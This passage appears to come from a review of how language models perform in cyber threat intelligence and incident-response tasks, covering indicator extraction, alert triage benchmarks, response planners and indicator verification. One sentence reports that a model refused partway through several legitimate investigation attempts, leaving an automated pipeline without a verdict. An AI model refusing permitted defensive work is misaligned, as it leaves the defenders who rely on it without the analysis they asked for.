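Models can also damage indicators that need no interpretation. In *Trust But Verify*, a paper from the security training organisation SANS, Peterson (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert 200 indicators (file hashes, web addresses and internet addresses) into STIX records. Every record was in valid STIX, but both models frequently left out hashes or converted them wrongly. A hash with one wrong character will almost certainly never match a file, so the resulting rule raises no alerts and nobody has a reason to check it. An ordinary conversion program does not make this kind of mistake, so there seems little reason to use a model for this.

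A model is more useful when the meaning of an indicator depends on the text around it. In *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, the security company SentinelOne notes that simple pattern matching already finds addresses and hashes accurately. It therefore designed its system to keep only the domains that played an active part in the attack, and to record whether each belongs to the attackers or is a hijacked legitimate site. A defender can then block the attackers' entire domain but only the malicious page on a hijacked site. In the fictitious example, this might have spared the real delivery firm's website.

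The instructions tell the model to ignore weak hints and to leave a field empty if the report is inconclusive. SentinelOne found that rewording the names of fields and labels measurably changed accuracy, so a score for one version of the instructions may not hold for the next. The system reads only text, so it misses anything shown as an image, such as a screenshot of the attackers' commands.

In a study it describes as preliminary, SentinelOne tested five models on 343 labelled indicators and 1,859 labelled details about them. It repeated each test until the estimated score was precise to within 5%. This accounts for random variation between runs when estimating the score, but that variation still affects a company that processes each report only once.

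### Naming the technique and telling the story

Assigning ATT&CK techniques was much harder than extracting indicators. Chen and colleagues tested models against 1,565 technique labels from experts. GPT-4o's precision was 0.28 and its recall 0.23, so for every 100 techniques the experts assigned, it found 23 and added 59 that the experts had not assigned. o3-mini had higher precision (0.35) but lower recall (0.18). Fine-tuning made GPT-4o worse on both measures.

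A sample report on a network of hijacked routers shows how such errors arise. The tool assigned the technique "Software Deployment Tools" because the attackers had used scripts to deploy malware. In ATT&CK, that technique covers only attackers who take over the systems a company uses to install software on its own computers. The model seems to have relied on the technique's name rather than its definition. Some of the mismatch may also come from the reference labels, which rest on expert judgement.

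Playbooks don't block techniques, so a wrong technique label does less immediate damage than a wrong domain. But a company may use the labels to decide which detection rules to write next, and could spend weeks preparing for something the attackers never did.

The models also had to describe the attackers and explain how the incident happened. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 out of 5 for factual accuracy on the attackers and 3.5 on the cause, while o3-mini scored 3.7 and 4.6. The cause of an incident is usually in the article, but a good profile of a group needs facts from many sources. Experts complained that the models' descriptions were accurate but lacked detail. Missing detail matters less for automatic response than for a published report.

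GPT-5 did far better at naming techniques in a different test. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 for GPT-5, while GPT-4o's results in the Microsoft test amount to an F1 of 0.25. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either of them is low. A better model surely accounts for some of the difference, but the Microsoft test was also harder. The model had to find every technique in an article unaided, whereas many of Meng and colleagues' tasks, which they adapted largely from existing benchmarks, only require it to judge a candidate, such as whether a given domain belongs to the attackers.

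### Three reasons for failure

Meng and colleagues tested 15 models on 28 tasks in four stages: putting evidence in context, identifying the attacker, predicting what will happen next and recommending a response. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time when it linked activity to a group, but 65% when it linked evidence to a vulnerability. Seven of the models were specialised in security, which often did not help. For example, the best of the seven had an F1 score of 0.57 at deciding whether an attack affected a given system, lower than the worst general model's 0.61.

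The researchers then examined the failures and found three main causes. One is spurious correlation, in which a model treats things as connected because they appear together. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins, for example, list many vulnerabilities. When a threat report mentioned PrintNightmare, a Windows printing flaw on one of these lists, GPT-5 wrongly inferred that attackers had exploited all the others on the list in the same campaign. A pipeline that acted on this inference would treat dozens of routine flaws as emergencies.

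Contradictory sources also cause errors. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories stated that the patches solved the problem, while others warned that the attackers kept their hidden access after patching. A system built on the Qwen model answered that the patches were enough. That answer came from one of its sources, so checking it against that source would not have revealed the error.

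Models also generalise poorly to new kinds of attack. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and the damage spread from suppliers to their customers, including the BBC. One model underestimated the impact because it treated the attack as a typical ransomware case with one victim. This weakness matters because defenders need help most with attacks that nobody has described before.

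The two most common specific problems the human annotators labeled were unseen attack patterns (23%) and conflicting reports (22%). One case could have several causes.

#### What reduced the failures

Meng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the simpler one, software changes details that should not affect the answer, such as the report's date or the victim's industry, and asks the model again. If the answer changes, it probably rested on the wrong evidence. The software then combines the answers to all the versions, giving less weight to uncertain ones. This improved every model on every task, though often only slightly. GPT-5's F1 score for spotting false flags, which are clues that attackers plant to incriminate someone else, rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while its score for putting indicators into a standard form rose by only 0.02.

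The method depends on knowing which details are irrelevant. In threat intelligence the date often matters, for instance because cloud providers reassign addresses, so a model may be right to change its answer when the date changes. The method also cannot detect false reports, because a model that relies on a false report will probably repeat its claims whatever the date. Detecting them requires separate tools.

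The other remedy is to use specific measures for each kind of failure. Some change what the model reads, for instance by adding dates to the evidence and grouping claims by source. Others limit what it may conclude, for instance by requiring a quotation to support every link between an attacker and a tool. In general-purpose models, failures caused by outdated evidence fell from 17.5% to 2.6% with both kinds of measure, and to 4.3% with only the changes to what the model reads. For misleading background details, such as the victim's region, limiting the model's conclusions helped more than changing what it reads.

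Apart from uneven coverage of regions and languages, new attack patterns remained the hardest problem the researchers measured. Even with all the measures in place, unseen patterns caused failures in 7.9% of cases for general models and 11.3% for specialised ones. This makes sense because better sorting of old reports cannot supply facts about an attack that nobody has written up yet.

### Who or what marks the answers

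Many of these results depend on how the researchers decided that an answer was wrong. Meng and colleagues advise against relying on a model to mark answers, even when there are hundreds of thousands, too many for people to read. When GPT-5 sorted failures by cause, it attributed 14.4% to overfitted reasoning, meaning that the model being tested had relied on memorised patterns, while human annotators attributed 7.6% to it. GPT-5 also attributed 10.3% of failures to things that merely appeared together in a report, compared with 4.1% for the humans.

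The researchers preferred a procedure in which four models label each case twice and people decide the cases where the models disagree or a model changes its label. Its results were closer to the human ones overall, but the published comparison covers only the share of failures attributed to each cause. A judge could get every share right and still assign the wrong cases to each cause. The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 made mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the preferred procedure did not. The procedure can also miss errors when all four models give the same wrong label both times, because people don't review those cases.

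Chen and colleagues got better results using GPT-4o to judge written descriptions. Experts reviewed its verdicts on about 100 articles, and the team revised the model's instructions over two rounds until it agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time. The two findings are compatible because using a detailed list of criteria to compare a description with an article is easier than working out why an answer went wrong. Agreement might also be lower on articles not used in the revisions.

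#### Why overlap with a reference rule means little

Meng and colleagues tested detection rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. They scored the rules with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words an output shares with a reference text. GPT-5 scored 0.38 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.48. Because BLEU compares only wording, these scores are almost no help in deciding which model's rules a company should install.

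A YARA rule for the malware in the fake delivery notices might list three pieces of text, one of which also occurs in many harmless installation programs, and flag a file only if it contains "all of them". If a model writes the same rule with "any of them", the overlap is almost perfect, but the new rule flags every one of those harmless programs. A playbook that deletes whatever the rule flags could then do considerable damage. Another model might write a rule that uses three different pieces of text from the same malware and catches it just as reliably with no false alarms, but this rule would have a much lower BLEU score.

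Overlap in wording is also a poor guide to the quality of prose. Chen and colleagues compared two summaries of a report on a Russian group called Water Gamayun. The shorter one scored higher on ROUGE, another measure of shared wording (0.34 against 0.31), but analysts found it too sparse to act on and preferred the longer one.

An alternative is to run the rule. *Assessing the Feasibility and Effectiveness of AI in CTI-Driven Threat Hunting* (West, 2026), another SANS paper, does this with hunting queries, which search a company's logs for signs of attacks that raised no alert. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot write queries from ten recent reports, and West validates them in Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's security products. Running a query can reveal that it refers to a nonexistent field, but a test system with little activity cannot show how many false alarms the query would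 raise in a company's own logs.

### Newer models

The published tests used older models than those now in use. West's paper came out in September 2026 but tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The Microsoft test used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Meng and colleagues used GPT-5. SentinelOne tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which date from late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so a precision of 0.82 from GPT-4o is not a reliable guide to the error rate of a product bought today.

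Some of the errors, such as losing track of which group did what over 3,000 words or confusing a commit ID with a file hash, will probably become rarer as models improve at careful reading. If two advisories disagree and neither gives its evidence, however, a better model may notice and report the conflict, but it cannot settle it by reading more carefully.

A company may also prefer a weaker model because it is faster. In the Microsoft test, o3-mini took more than two hours to extract the indicators, while GPT-4o took less than ten minutes and was less than three points lower in precision. A team that processes thousands of articles a week could reasonably choose the faster model and accept more errors, as long as a person or a program catches them before a playbook runs.

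The best evidence of a pipeline's accuracy is a test of that pipeline. A security team can label the indicators in recent reports, preferably ones published after the model's training ended, run the model on each report several times, and count the entries that are wrong, missing or different from run to run. A few hundred indicators are enough to reveal a model that is wrong one time in six, but not to show that a model is safe to run unsupervised. If all 300 extracted indicators in a test are correct, the true error rate could still be about 1%, even assuming that errors are independent. If the 300 indicators come from only five reports, the test is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on other reports.

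## Tests of models that judge alerts and plan responses

Once a company has turned threat intelligence into detection rules, a person or a machine has to decide which of the resulting alerts are real and how to respond. Researchers have tested models on both decisions, but almost always separately. The tests of judgement end when the model gives its verdict, and the tests of response nearly always begin with a genuine attack.

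### Sorting real alerts from harmless ones

The base-rate example took its 8% false positive rate from SIABENCH, the benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts and cleared 46 of the 50 harmless ones. (The whole benchmark contains 135 alert scenarios.)

A balanced set like this is a good test of whether a model can tell the two kinds of alert apart. A model that called every alert harmless would be right 99% of the time if only one alert in a hundred were real, but only half the time with 50 of each.

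Small error rates are harder to measure with so few alerts. A model that misses 5% of attacks would still catch all 50 in a test about 8% of the time. If a model wrongly flags four of 50 harmless alerts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. With one attack per hundred alerts, its precision would be 31% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end. Even this range assumes that the test alerts resemble the company's own.

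Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services ran a larger test, *SIR-Bench*, on their own agent. They took 129 patterns from anonymised records of past incidents, built similar cloud systems and repeated the attacks. A language model varied details such as names and regions, and engineers rejected about 15% of the variations. The resulting 794 cases include 475 attacks and 319 harmless events that look suspicious, such as an owner deliberately making a storage folder public. Because there are about six cases per pattern, the set is less informative than 794 unrelated incidents would be.

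The engineers knew what had happened because they had staged the events. Even so, independent labels matched on the verdict only 94% of the time, which suggests that the evidence is not always enough to determine the verdict.

The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and cleared 73.4% of the harmless events, which means it missed 14 attacks and raised 85 false alarms. But the results for the four types of attack imply about 100 false alarms, or 69% of harmless events cleared. The agent did worst on harmless events that resembled a malicious file running, and wrongly flagged more than half of them. Begimher and colleagues attribute the weak results for this type to a lack of logs from inside the machines.

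By one estimate, experienced analysts catch 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms. These figures come from operational data rather than the same 794 cases, so they are a rough guide at best.

#### A score that forgives false alarms

SIR-Bench combines the two rates into one score that weights catching attacks nine times as heavily as clearing harmless events. Begimher and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. That argument does not hold when the verdict triggers a playbook, because a false alarm then sets off a response to a harmless event.

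Because of the weighting, the agent scored 0.891 out of 1 on the malicious-file cases even though it flagged more than half of the harmless events. Human analysts would score an estimated 0.86 across all cases. A company that chose an agent by this score could therefore end up with one that isolates far more healthy machines than its analysts would.

#### Evidence beyond the alert

An agent can reach the right verdict by guessing from the type of alert, or by restating the alert in more confident language. To detect this, SIR-Bench also counts new findings, meaning evidence for or against an attack that was not in the alert and that the agent had to query the logs to discover. For example, if the alert reports stolen login details, a new finding might be that the thief used them to copy data from a storage folder.

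The agent reported an average of 5.67 new findings per case, but found only 41.9% of those the engineers expected in the attack cases. These omissions could matter more for the response than the verdict does. If the agent correctly recognises an attack but misses a second stolen account, disabling only the first leaves the attacker with access.

Software checks whether a finding matches the engineers' list by measuring shared wording, and its results agreed with human judges 91.3% of the time. As with detection rules, this measure can be misleading, because a finding and its denial may differ by a single word.

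### From a prepared question to raw logs

Models do very well when someone has already worked out what to ask. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) put 31 questions to models from the first half of 2026 and later. The questions came from a public competition in which players investigate two attacks on a fictional company. The models could search the company's logs and look up names and files in a few outside services. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and GPT-5.5 81.0%.

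The models had a good deal of help in reaching these scores. For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt included findings from earlier questions, and a wrong answer made a hint available for a deduction of some points. The competition dates from 2017, and some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without opening the logs. Kassianik and colleagues therefore warn against taking the absolute scores at face value.

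A larger budget did little to help a model that searched poorly. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, while its tool calls rose from 4,450 to 4,938. Opus 4.8 needed 603 tool calls. Claude Fable 5 needed only 309 and scored 88.4%, but refusals affected 5 of its 93 attempts. If a model refuses partway through an investigation in an automatic pipeline, the attack continues and the playbook has no verdict to act on.

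The wording of a question can also give away part of the answer. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 incidents from training platforms for analysts and rewrote the questions to remove such clues. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" reveals that a port scan took place, so they first ask whether there is any evidence of one, and only then ask for the address. However, all 25 incidents are real attacks, so a model that assumes an attack has happened is always right about that.

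#### When nobody has asked the right question

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests five leading models on operating-system records of which program opened which file or contacted which machine. Nothing malicious happens in 15 of its 51 scenarios. In some scenarios, the model has to decide whether an alert is real, and in others it has to look for signs that an attacker has secured continued access, moved to another machine or stolen data. The researchers either staged the attacks or took them from a public military research dataset with a published timeline.

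The models had mixed results and often reported harmless activity as an attack. Several were good at detecting data theft, with many correct detections and few false alarms. One likely reason is that sending a private file to an outside machine is fairly distinctive. The other kinds of attack activity resemble many harmless events. Ordinary software also sets itself to restart after a reboot, and administrators routinely connect to other people's machines. Based on the models' explanations, Anand and colleagues think that unusual names and high volumes of activity made the models more likely to report an attack. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

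The amount of text is a second difficulty. One staged attack lasted five minutes and produced 1,229,728 log lines. The researchers converted such logs into short statements of which program did what to which file or machine, reducing this log to 5,198 lines. For some models, the shorter form improved the results on every task. Larger models did not always beat smaller ones. A change of prompt that helped one model could hurt another, so a company cannot assume that prompts tuned for one model will suit its replacement.

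Fixed steps also made four small models, including GPT-5-mini, significantly more accurate in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026). The investigation starts from an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". A standard query counts the events and lists the busiest addresses. The model then chooses from four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and searches the remaining logs for keywords. A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for one more round.

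The evidence is narrow because the logs come from one web server and cover only one half-hour with an attack and one without. Running a model on them a hundred times shows how consistent its verdict is, but gives little evidence of how it would judge other attacks. The instructions also list repeated login failures and scanning among the behaviours to look for, and the attack included both password guessing and reconnaissance. The third call receives only the summary, so it cannot use anything the second call left out.

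Open-ended threat hunting starts without even an alert, so the hunter has to decide what to look for, where to look and when to stop. According to Kassianik and colleagues, the Cyber Defense Benchmark by Kumar and colleagues (2026) tests this on raw Windows event logs. Because no alert has filtered the activity first, the base rate of attacks is lower, and the same tendency to suspect harmless activity would produce far more false alarms per attack found.

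These studies used different models and logs, so the gap between 93.9% on prepared questions and mixed results on system logs does not measure how much harder the logs are. Comparisons within a study are better evidence. The same models became more accurate when they followed a fixed procedure, and some improved when they read shorter logs. Scores are likely to stay high if a person or an ordinary program has already narrowed the search and the event has few innocent explanations.

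### Abstaining when predictions disagree

Planning a response differs from judging alerts because the model has to predict what its actions will do. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) let the model abstain from acting if its predictions are inconsistent.

At each step, the model proposes three actions and predicts how long the recovery will take after each one. The method turns the spread of the three predictions into a consistency score between 0 and 1:

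consistency = e^(−0.9 × average squared distance from the mean)

If the score is above a threshold, the method chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains and either tests its preferred action on a replica of the network or asks an expert about it. It then adds the result to the prompt and generates three new candidate actions.

The paper gives an example in which an operator responds to a suspected SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. The model predicts a remaining time of 10 if the operator isolates the database server, 12 if they block the attacker's address and 11 if they update the firewall rules. The mean is 11, and the average squared distance from it is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. The consistency is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

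Hammar and colleagues present this as a case of similar predictions, but at the threshold of 0.9 used in their experiments, the method would abstain and test isolating the database server first. The threshold is so strict that two predictions of 10 and one of 11 fail, with a consistency of 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, the method acts only when all three are equal, and it then picks among the three actions at random.

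The consistency score compares predicted times, not the actions themselves. It can detect guessing but not an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose the model wrongly classifies the logistics company's name resolver as infected. It might propose three ways of disconnecting the resolver and predict six remaining steps for each. The score would be the maximum of 1, and the resolver would go offline.

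#### What the guarantee covers

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected time to recovery. The definition covers useless actions, such as patching a flaw that does not exist, and harmful ones, such as shutting down an unrelated server.

To set the threshold, they collected 100 cases in which the method would have chosen a hallucinated action. Letting through at most 5% of such cases means sorting the 100 by consistency and setting the threshold at the 96th lowest score. This guarantees that if the next case would also lead the method to choose a hallucinated action, the probability that it acts instead of abstaining is at most 5%. The proof is short and works for any measure of consistency.

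The guarantee limits something like a false positive rate, so more than 5% of the actions the method takes can be bad. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the model's preferred action is bad 800 times and good 200 times. The method lets through at most about 40 of the bad actions. If 40 get through and the method also abstains from half of the good ones, it takes 140 actions, and 29% of them are bad. This share depends on how often the model proposes bad actions, just as precision depends on the base rate.

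The guarantee also assumes that the 100 cases and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. The researchers obtained the 100 cases by prompting the model about example incidents and checking the actions by hand. A company with different systems would need its own cases, and an attacker who does something new can still break the assumption.

The guarantee also applies to only one set of candidates, but the method keeps trying after it abstains. If it made ten bad proposals in a row, each with an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 40%. The feedback is meant to prevent such a run. A second proof shows that the method will eventually find a consistent set of candidates, but it assumes that the model updates its beliefs as an ideal statistician would and that the feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of each action's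 effect. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action was or was not effective.

#### The measured gains

The test used logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The researchers wrote the correct response plans themselves from the known timeline of each attack. A system counts as recovered once the plan has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the weakness and restored service.

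The method needed 12.02 actions on average, about 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The maximum reduction was 30%. These figures are for actions, not minutes. Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. Without either the predictions or the feedback, the average plan grew from 12 actions to 21.

Part of the method's advantage probably comes from help that the general models apparently lacked. It used a small model that the researchers had trained for incident response, and it received an assessment of its preferred action whenever it abstained. It asked for this feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of the requests were unnecessary. In a real incident, each request would mean testing the action on a replica or interrupting an expert while the attacker keeps working.

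### Planners that always choose an action

The same team's earlier planner, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), has no option to abstain. It uses a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 68,000 incidents with worked responses. The planner looks up current information about the indicators in the logs, proposes three actions, simulates the rest of the recovery for each one and takes the action with the shortest simulated recovery. Its recoveries were up to 22% shorter than those of much larger models.

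It also comes with a guarantee. If at least one of the three candidates is useful, the planner will choose a useful one, provided that its predictions are accurate enough. The proof requires

d > 2 × e × J × (K + 1),

where d is the least that any useful action shortens the recovery, e is the prediction error, and J and K are the longest actual and predicted recovery times. Suppose that a useful action saves at least one step and no recovery takes more than ten. Then e has to be below 1 / 220, or about 0.0045. A model that gives an outcome a probability of 98% when the true figure is 99% has an error of at least 0.02, because the missing point has to go to some other outcome. The planner may well choose good actions with much worse predictions, but the guarantee would not explain why.

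Better predictions do not help if all three candidate actions are bad. If a model proposes a bad action 20% of the time and its errors are independent, all three will be bad 0.8% of the time. Independence is doubtful here, because the same model proposes all three from the same logs.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) adds a check on whether the planner has identified the attack correctly. The agent estimates the attacker's tactics and predicts which alerts should appear next. If the real alerts differ, it uses GPT-5.2 to generate a different estimate of the tactics and plans again. The agent recovered up to 23% faster than the general models. Removing the step that revises the estimate made only a modest difference. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the test plans had only about five actions.

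Alerts are hardest to predict when there is no attack, because false alarms follow no pattern. The agent's F1 score was 0.57 for normal activity, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack. The agent is also slow, taking an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one high-end graphics processor. A junior analyst could have isolated the logistics company's laptop well before then. Gao and colleagues call speed the main limitation of their approach.

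### A trained policy with five permitted actions

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, argue that a language model should not choose the action, because a large network has too many machines and logins to describe in a prompt and free text is a poor basis for an action such as isolating a machine. In their system, a program summarises the recent logins around a suspicious machine as a list of 64 numbers. A policy, a program trained by rewarding good choices, uses those numbers to pick one of five permitted actions. A language model writes an explanation for the analyst, and a second language model checks whether the evidence supports the proposed action.

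Four of the five actions look up information in the endpoint agent, the directory of user accounts, threat intelligence or the firewall. The fifth ends the investigation with a verdict, and the policy can use it only after gathering evidence from at least two sources. The short list makes the investigation predictable and easy to audit. But although the aim is automatic containment, none of the actions disconnects anything, so somebody still has to decide which machine to isolate.

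The system had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 on eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that were not used to train the policy. The ground truth was a record of staged attacks. Vallabhaneni and colleagues claim the best F1 score among comparable detectors, but in their own comparison an earlier system, LMDetect, scored 0.92 and theirs scored 0.89.

They also report a full cycle from detection to human approval in 6.3 seconds, but their breakdown of this time ends when the explanation appears on the analyst's screen, so it includes no human step. Writing the explanation takes 3.8 seconds. Another 2.3 seconds pass before the first alert, which the system raises when a machine makes 25 logins within ten seconds. The test supplied ten logins a second, so most of this delay was the wait for the 25th login. An attacker who made two logins a second would never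 trigger the alert.

The design includes safeguards that the other planners lack. Each proposed action comes with a script to undo it, and a person must approve disconnecting a machine. A replica of the network is meant to catch mistakes such as isolating the only name server, which is what cut off the logistics company's staff. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe these safeguards in detail but give no test results for them, so it is unknown how often the replica would have caught that mistake.

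### Did the tests count the harm of a wrong action?

None of these tests measured how much a wrong response would disrupt a company. The table shows what each test scored and the penalty, if any, for a needless but disruptive action.

| System | What the test scored | Cost of one needless isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that can abstain (Hammar and colleagues, 2026) | Number of actions, share of ineffective actions, failed recoveries | One extra action |
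| Lightweight planner (Hammar and colleagues, 2025) | Number of actions, failed recoveries | One extra action |
| End-to-end agent (Gao and colleagues) | Number of actions with penalties, failed recoveries | Two units, against 20 for a failed recovery |
| SENTINEL-RL (Vallabhaneni and colleagues) | Correct verdicts, speed | Not tested |

Suppose one plan stops an attack in five actions, one of which needlessly isolates the server that takes orders. A second plan takes six actions and leaves the server running. Counting actions ranks the first plan higher, even though its needless isolation does 200,000 of damage at the costs in the earlier example.

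Gao and colleagues come closest to scoring this harm, but they give an unnecessary shutdown the same penalty as an unnecessary copy of a log file. GPT-5.2 decides which steps are superfluous and also helps the agent revise its plan, so it may overlook mistakes that it helped to cause. The agent's instructions describe the recovery as six conditions that can change from false to true but never back. The agent can therefore predict that an action that breaks a working service will make no progress, but not that it will make the state of the network worse.

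SENTINEL-RL is ambiguous about whether its reward penalises disruption to the business. Its table of safeguards lists such a penalty, but in the experiment as described, the policy earned a reward only for a correct verdict. The two Hammar papers measure wasted steps. The method in the 2026 paper could take into account a requirement such as keeping a service available, and its prompt includes an instruction to minimise unnecessary disruption, but the experiments did not score whether the model did so.

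A planner can do even more harm if the alert was false. Only the 2025 planner's test is described as including false alarms, with five alongside 25 real incidents. Five cases are too few to distinguish a planner that acts on 1% of false alarms from one that acts on 20%, because the second would make no mistakes on five about a third of the time.

Existing datasets could support a better test. Researchers could assign each action a penalty based on the machine it affects, as the threshold calculation does, and include harmless alerts for which the best plan is to do nothing. SIR-Bench has 319 such alerts. Running a planner on the 85 or 100 that its agent wrongly flagged would show what the planner does after a false alarm when nobody reads the verdict first.

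## Tests of automatic checks on threat intelligence

Errors in an indicator are easiest to fix before it becomes a rule, and software can check an indicator in seconds. But most automatic checks cover only one or two of the several ways an indicator can be wrong.

### What there is to verify

Before the logistics company relies on its entry for parcel-update.example, it needs the answers to four questions.

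| Question | How the entry could fail | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source say it? | The report mentions the domain as a harmless site | Find the exact text, and have a model judge how the report describes it |
| Is the source right? | The security firm misread its own evidence | Look for other people's evidence |
| Is it still true? | The criminals gave up the domain and someone else registered it | Compare dates and look the domain up again |
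| Does it apply here? | The machine that matches is the company's name resolver | Compare the match with logs and a list of machines |

Software is best at establishing what the source says, because the report contains the whole answer. Establishing whether the source is right is much harder. A program usually can't inspect the criminals' server, so it relies on other people's conclusions about it, and for a new attack there may not be any yet. Checking whether the entry applies to a particular company requires records that only the company has, and these are often incomplete.

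### Looking up an indicator

The simplest check sends the indicator to a public platform that collects verdicts from many sources. Ali, Hwang and Lin (2025), in *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence*, took 600 indicators from threat reports and looked them up on three platforms in February 2025. They counted an indicator as malicious if at least two of VirusTotal's roughly 88 sources flagged it, or if AlienVault had at least two entries on it. VirusTotal flagged 83.7% of the indicators and AlienVault 74.1%, so the two disagreed on almost one in ten at the very least. MetaDefender, which has about eight sources, flagged hardly any. (The paper gives its share as 0.02%, which would be less than one indicator, so the true figure may be 2%.)

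A company that blocked only what VirusTotal flagged would have discarded about 98 of the 600. Some were probably harmless, but all came from threat reports, so many may have been real traces of attacks.

A missing record is much stronger evidence that an old domain is harmless than that a new one is. Suppose a database lists 70% of malicious domains that are a year old, 10% of those registered this week and 1% of harmless domains of any age. Before the lookup, the company thinks a domain has a 50% chance of being malicious. If the database does not list it, that probability falls to 23% for a year-old domain, which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.99), but only to 48% for one registered this week, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99). The company has therefore learned almost nothing about parcel-update.example from the lookup, and it is a mistake for a pipeline to store the result as "harmless".

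Platforms also show when they last updated a record, which helps indicate whether it is still true. VirusTotal's domain records were 10 days old on average, MetaDefender's 2 days and AlienVault's 276 days. For file hashes, the averages were 44, 363 and 297 days. Age matters more for domains than for hashes because a domain can change owners.

A recent verdict can still be wrong, however. MetaDefender had the newest records on domains and web addresses, but it flagged hardly anything. Its records on web addresses were on average 0.03 days (about 43 minutes) old, which suggests that the researchers' own lookups triggered many of the updates.

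Ali and colleagues also score each platform for relevance, by which they mean how many of its data fields match the STIX format. This score would be the same for every company, so it cannot show whether an indicator applies to a particular company.

### Comparing a report with a knowledge graph

A lookup can check an address or a hash, but not a sentence such as "this group breaks in through stolen email accounts". *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) checks sentences against a knowledge graph, a collection of linked facts, built from other reports. Each node is a paragraph, and the software links paragraphs that are next to each other in a report, share keywords or have very similar meanings.

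A language model first extracts the main points of the report under test: who attacked, how and when. It splits each point into separate claims and reduces each claim to a triple, such as "APT34, uses, phishing". The software then searches the part of the graph about the same group for matching triples, and the model decides whether they support the claim. A point passes if the model finds that its claims are supported.

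Wu and colleagues tested KGV on 864 points from 200 reports. It had an F1 score of 0.981, compared with 0.924 for GPT-4 alone and 0.918 for KGV without the graph. An earlier version that judged whole points without splitting them made 112 errors, and the final version made 22.

These scores look better than they are because 653 of the 864 points were true. If true points count as the positives, as the number of errors suggests, a program that accepted everything would score 0.86. The graph still helped considerably, though 0.918 is not far above that. A model wrote the false points, and people checked and edited them, so honest mistakes in real reports, such as a misdated attack, might be easier or harder to find.

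Wu and colleagues describe the 800 reports used to build the graph as fully verified, but their data table implies that 370 of them are false. The scores may still be sound if the table is wrong, but if it is right, the graph contains many false statements and matching it is poor evidence of truth.

#### What happens when the graph has no entry

The worked examples show how KGV treats claims that its graph does not cover. One point states that attackers' malware appeared between 12:00 and 14:00. The earlier version accepted this because nothing in the graph contradicted it. The final version rejected it because nothing supported it. (The final version also restated the time as 02:00 to 04:00 before searching, so it was checking a claim that the report had not made.)

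If a program accepts every claim that isn't contradicted, it will accept fabricated ones. If it rejects every claim that isn't supported, it will reject the first report of every new attack, so neither rule works for new threats. KGV also searches by the attackers' name, so it can't find entries for a group that nobody has named yet.

In another example, KGV rejects the statement that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory about the Chinese group BlackTech on 27 September 2023. CISA did issue the advisory that day, but even this well-known event was missing from the graph, and the date KGV found there belonged to something else.

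A better design would have a third answer, "no record". The company could then decide what to do based on how much harm a wrong block would do, or ask an analyst.

### Agreement between feeds

Many defenders trust an indicator more if several feeds list it. How much more they should trust it depends on how the feeds got their entries.

Feeds can disagree simply because they cover different parts of the internet. Suppose there are 10,000 malicious domains, and each of two feeds independently lists 1,000 of them. On average, 100 domains appear in both feeds and 1,900 appear in at least one. A playbook that blocks a domain only when both feeds list it would block 100 and ignore the other 1,800, even though every entry is correct. Ali and colleagues found such gaps between the platforms they compared. AlienVault had no information on many domains that the others had recorded. The rule works especially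 badly for new domains, because it can't block one until a second feed lists it.

Feeds can also agree because they copy each other. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025) describes criminals who claim major data breaches that turn out to be invented or based on old data. News media repeat the claims, or feeds collect them, before anyone has verified them. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but a program that counts sources would treat each repetition as a confirmation.

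Shared errors are a good way to detect copying between feeds. If two feeds each wrongly list 100 of the same 10,000 harmless sites, they should share about one error by chance. If they share 60, they probably have a common source. Shared correct entries are less informative, because two competent teams will both find a busy malicious domain. Some harmless sites look suspicious to everyone, so a few shared errors prove little.

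#### When a platform asks many sources

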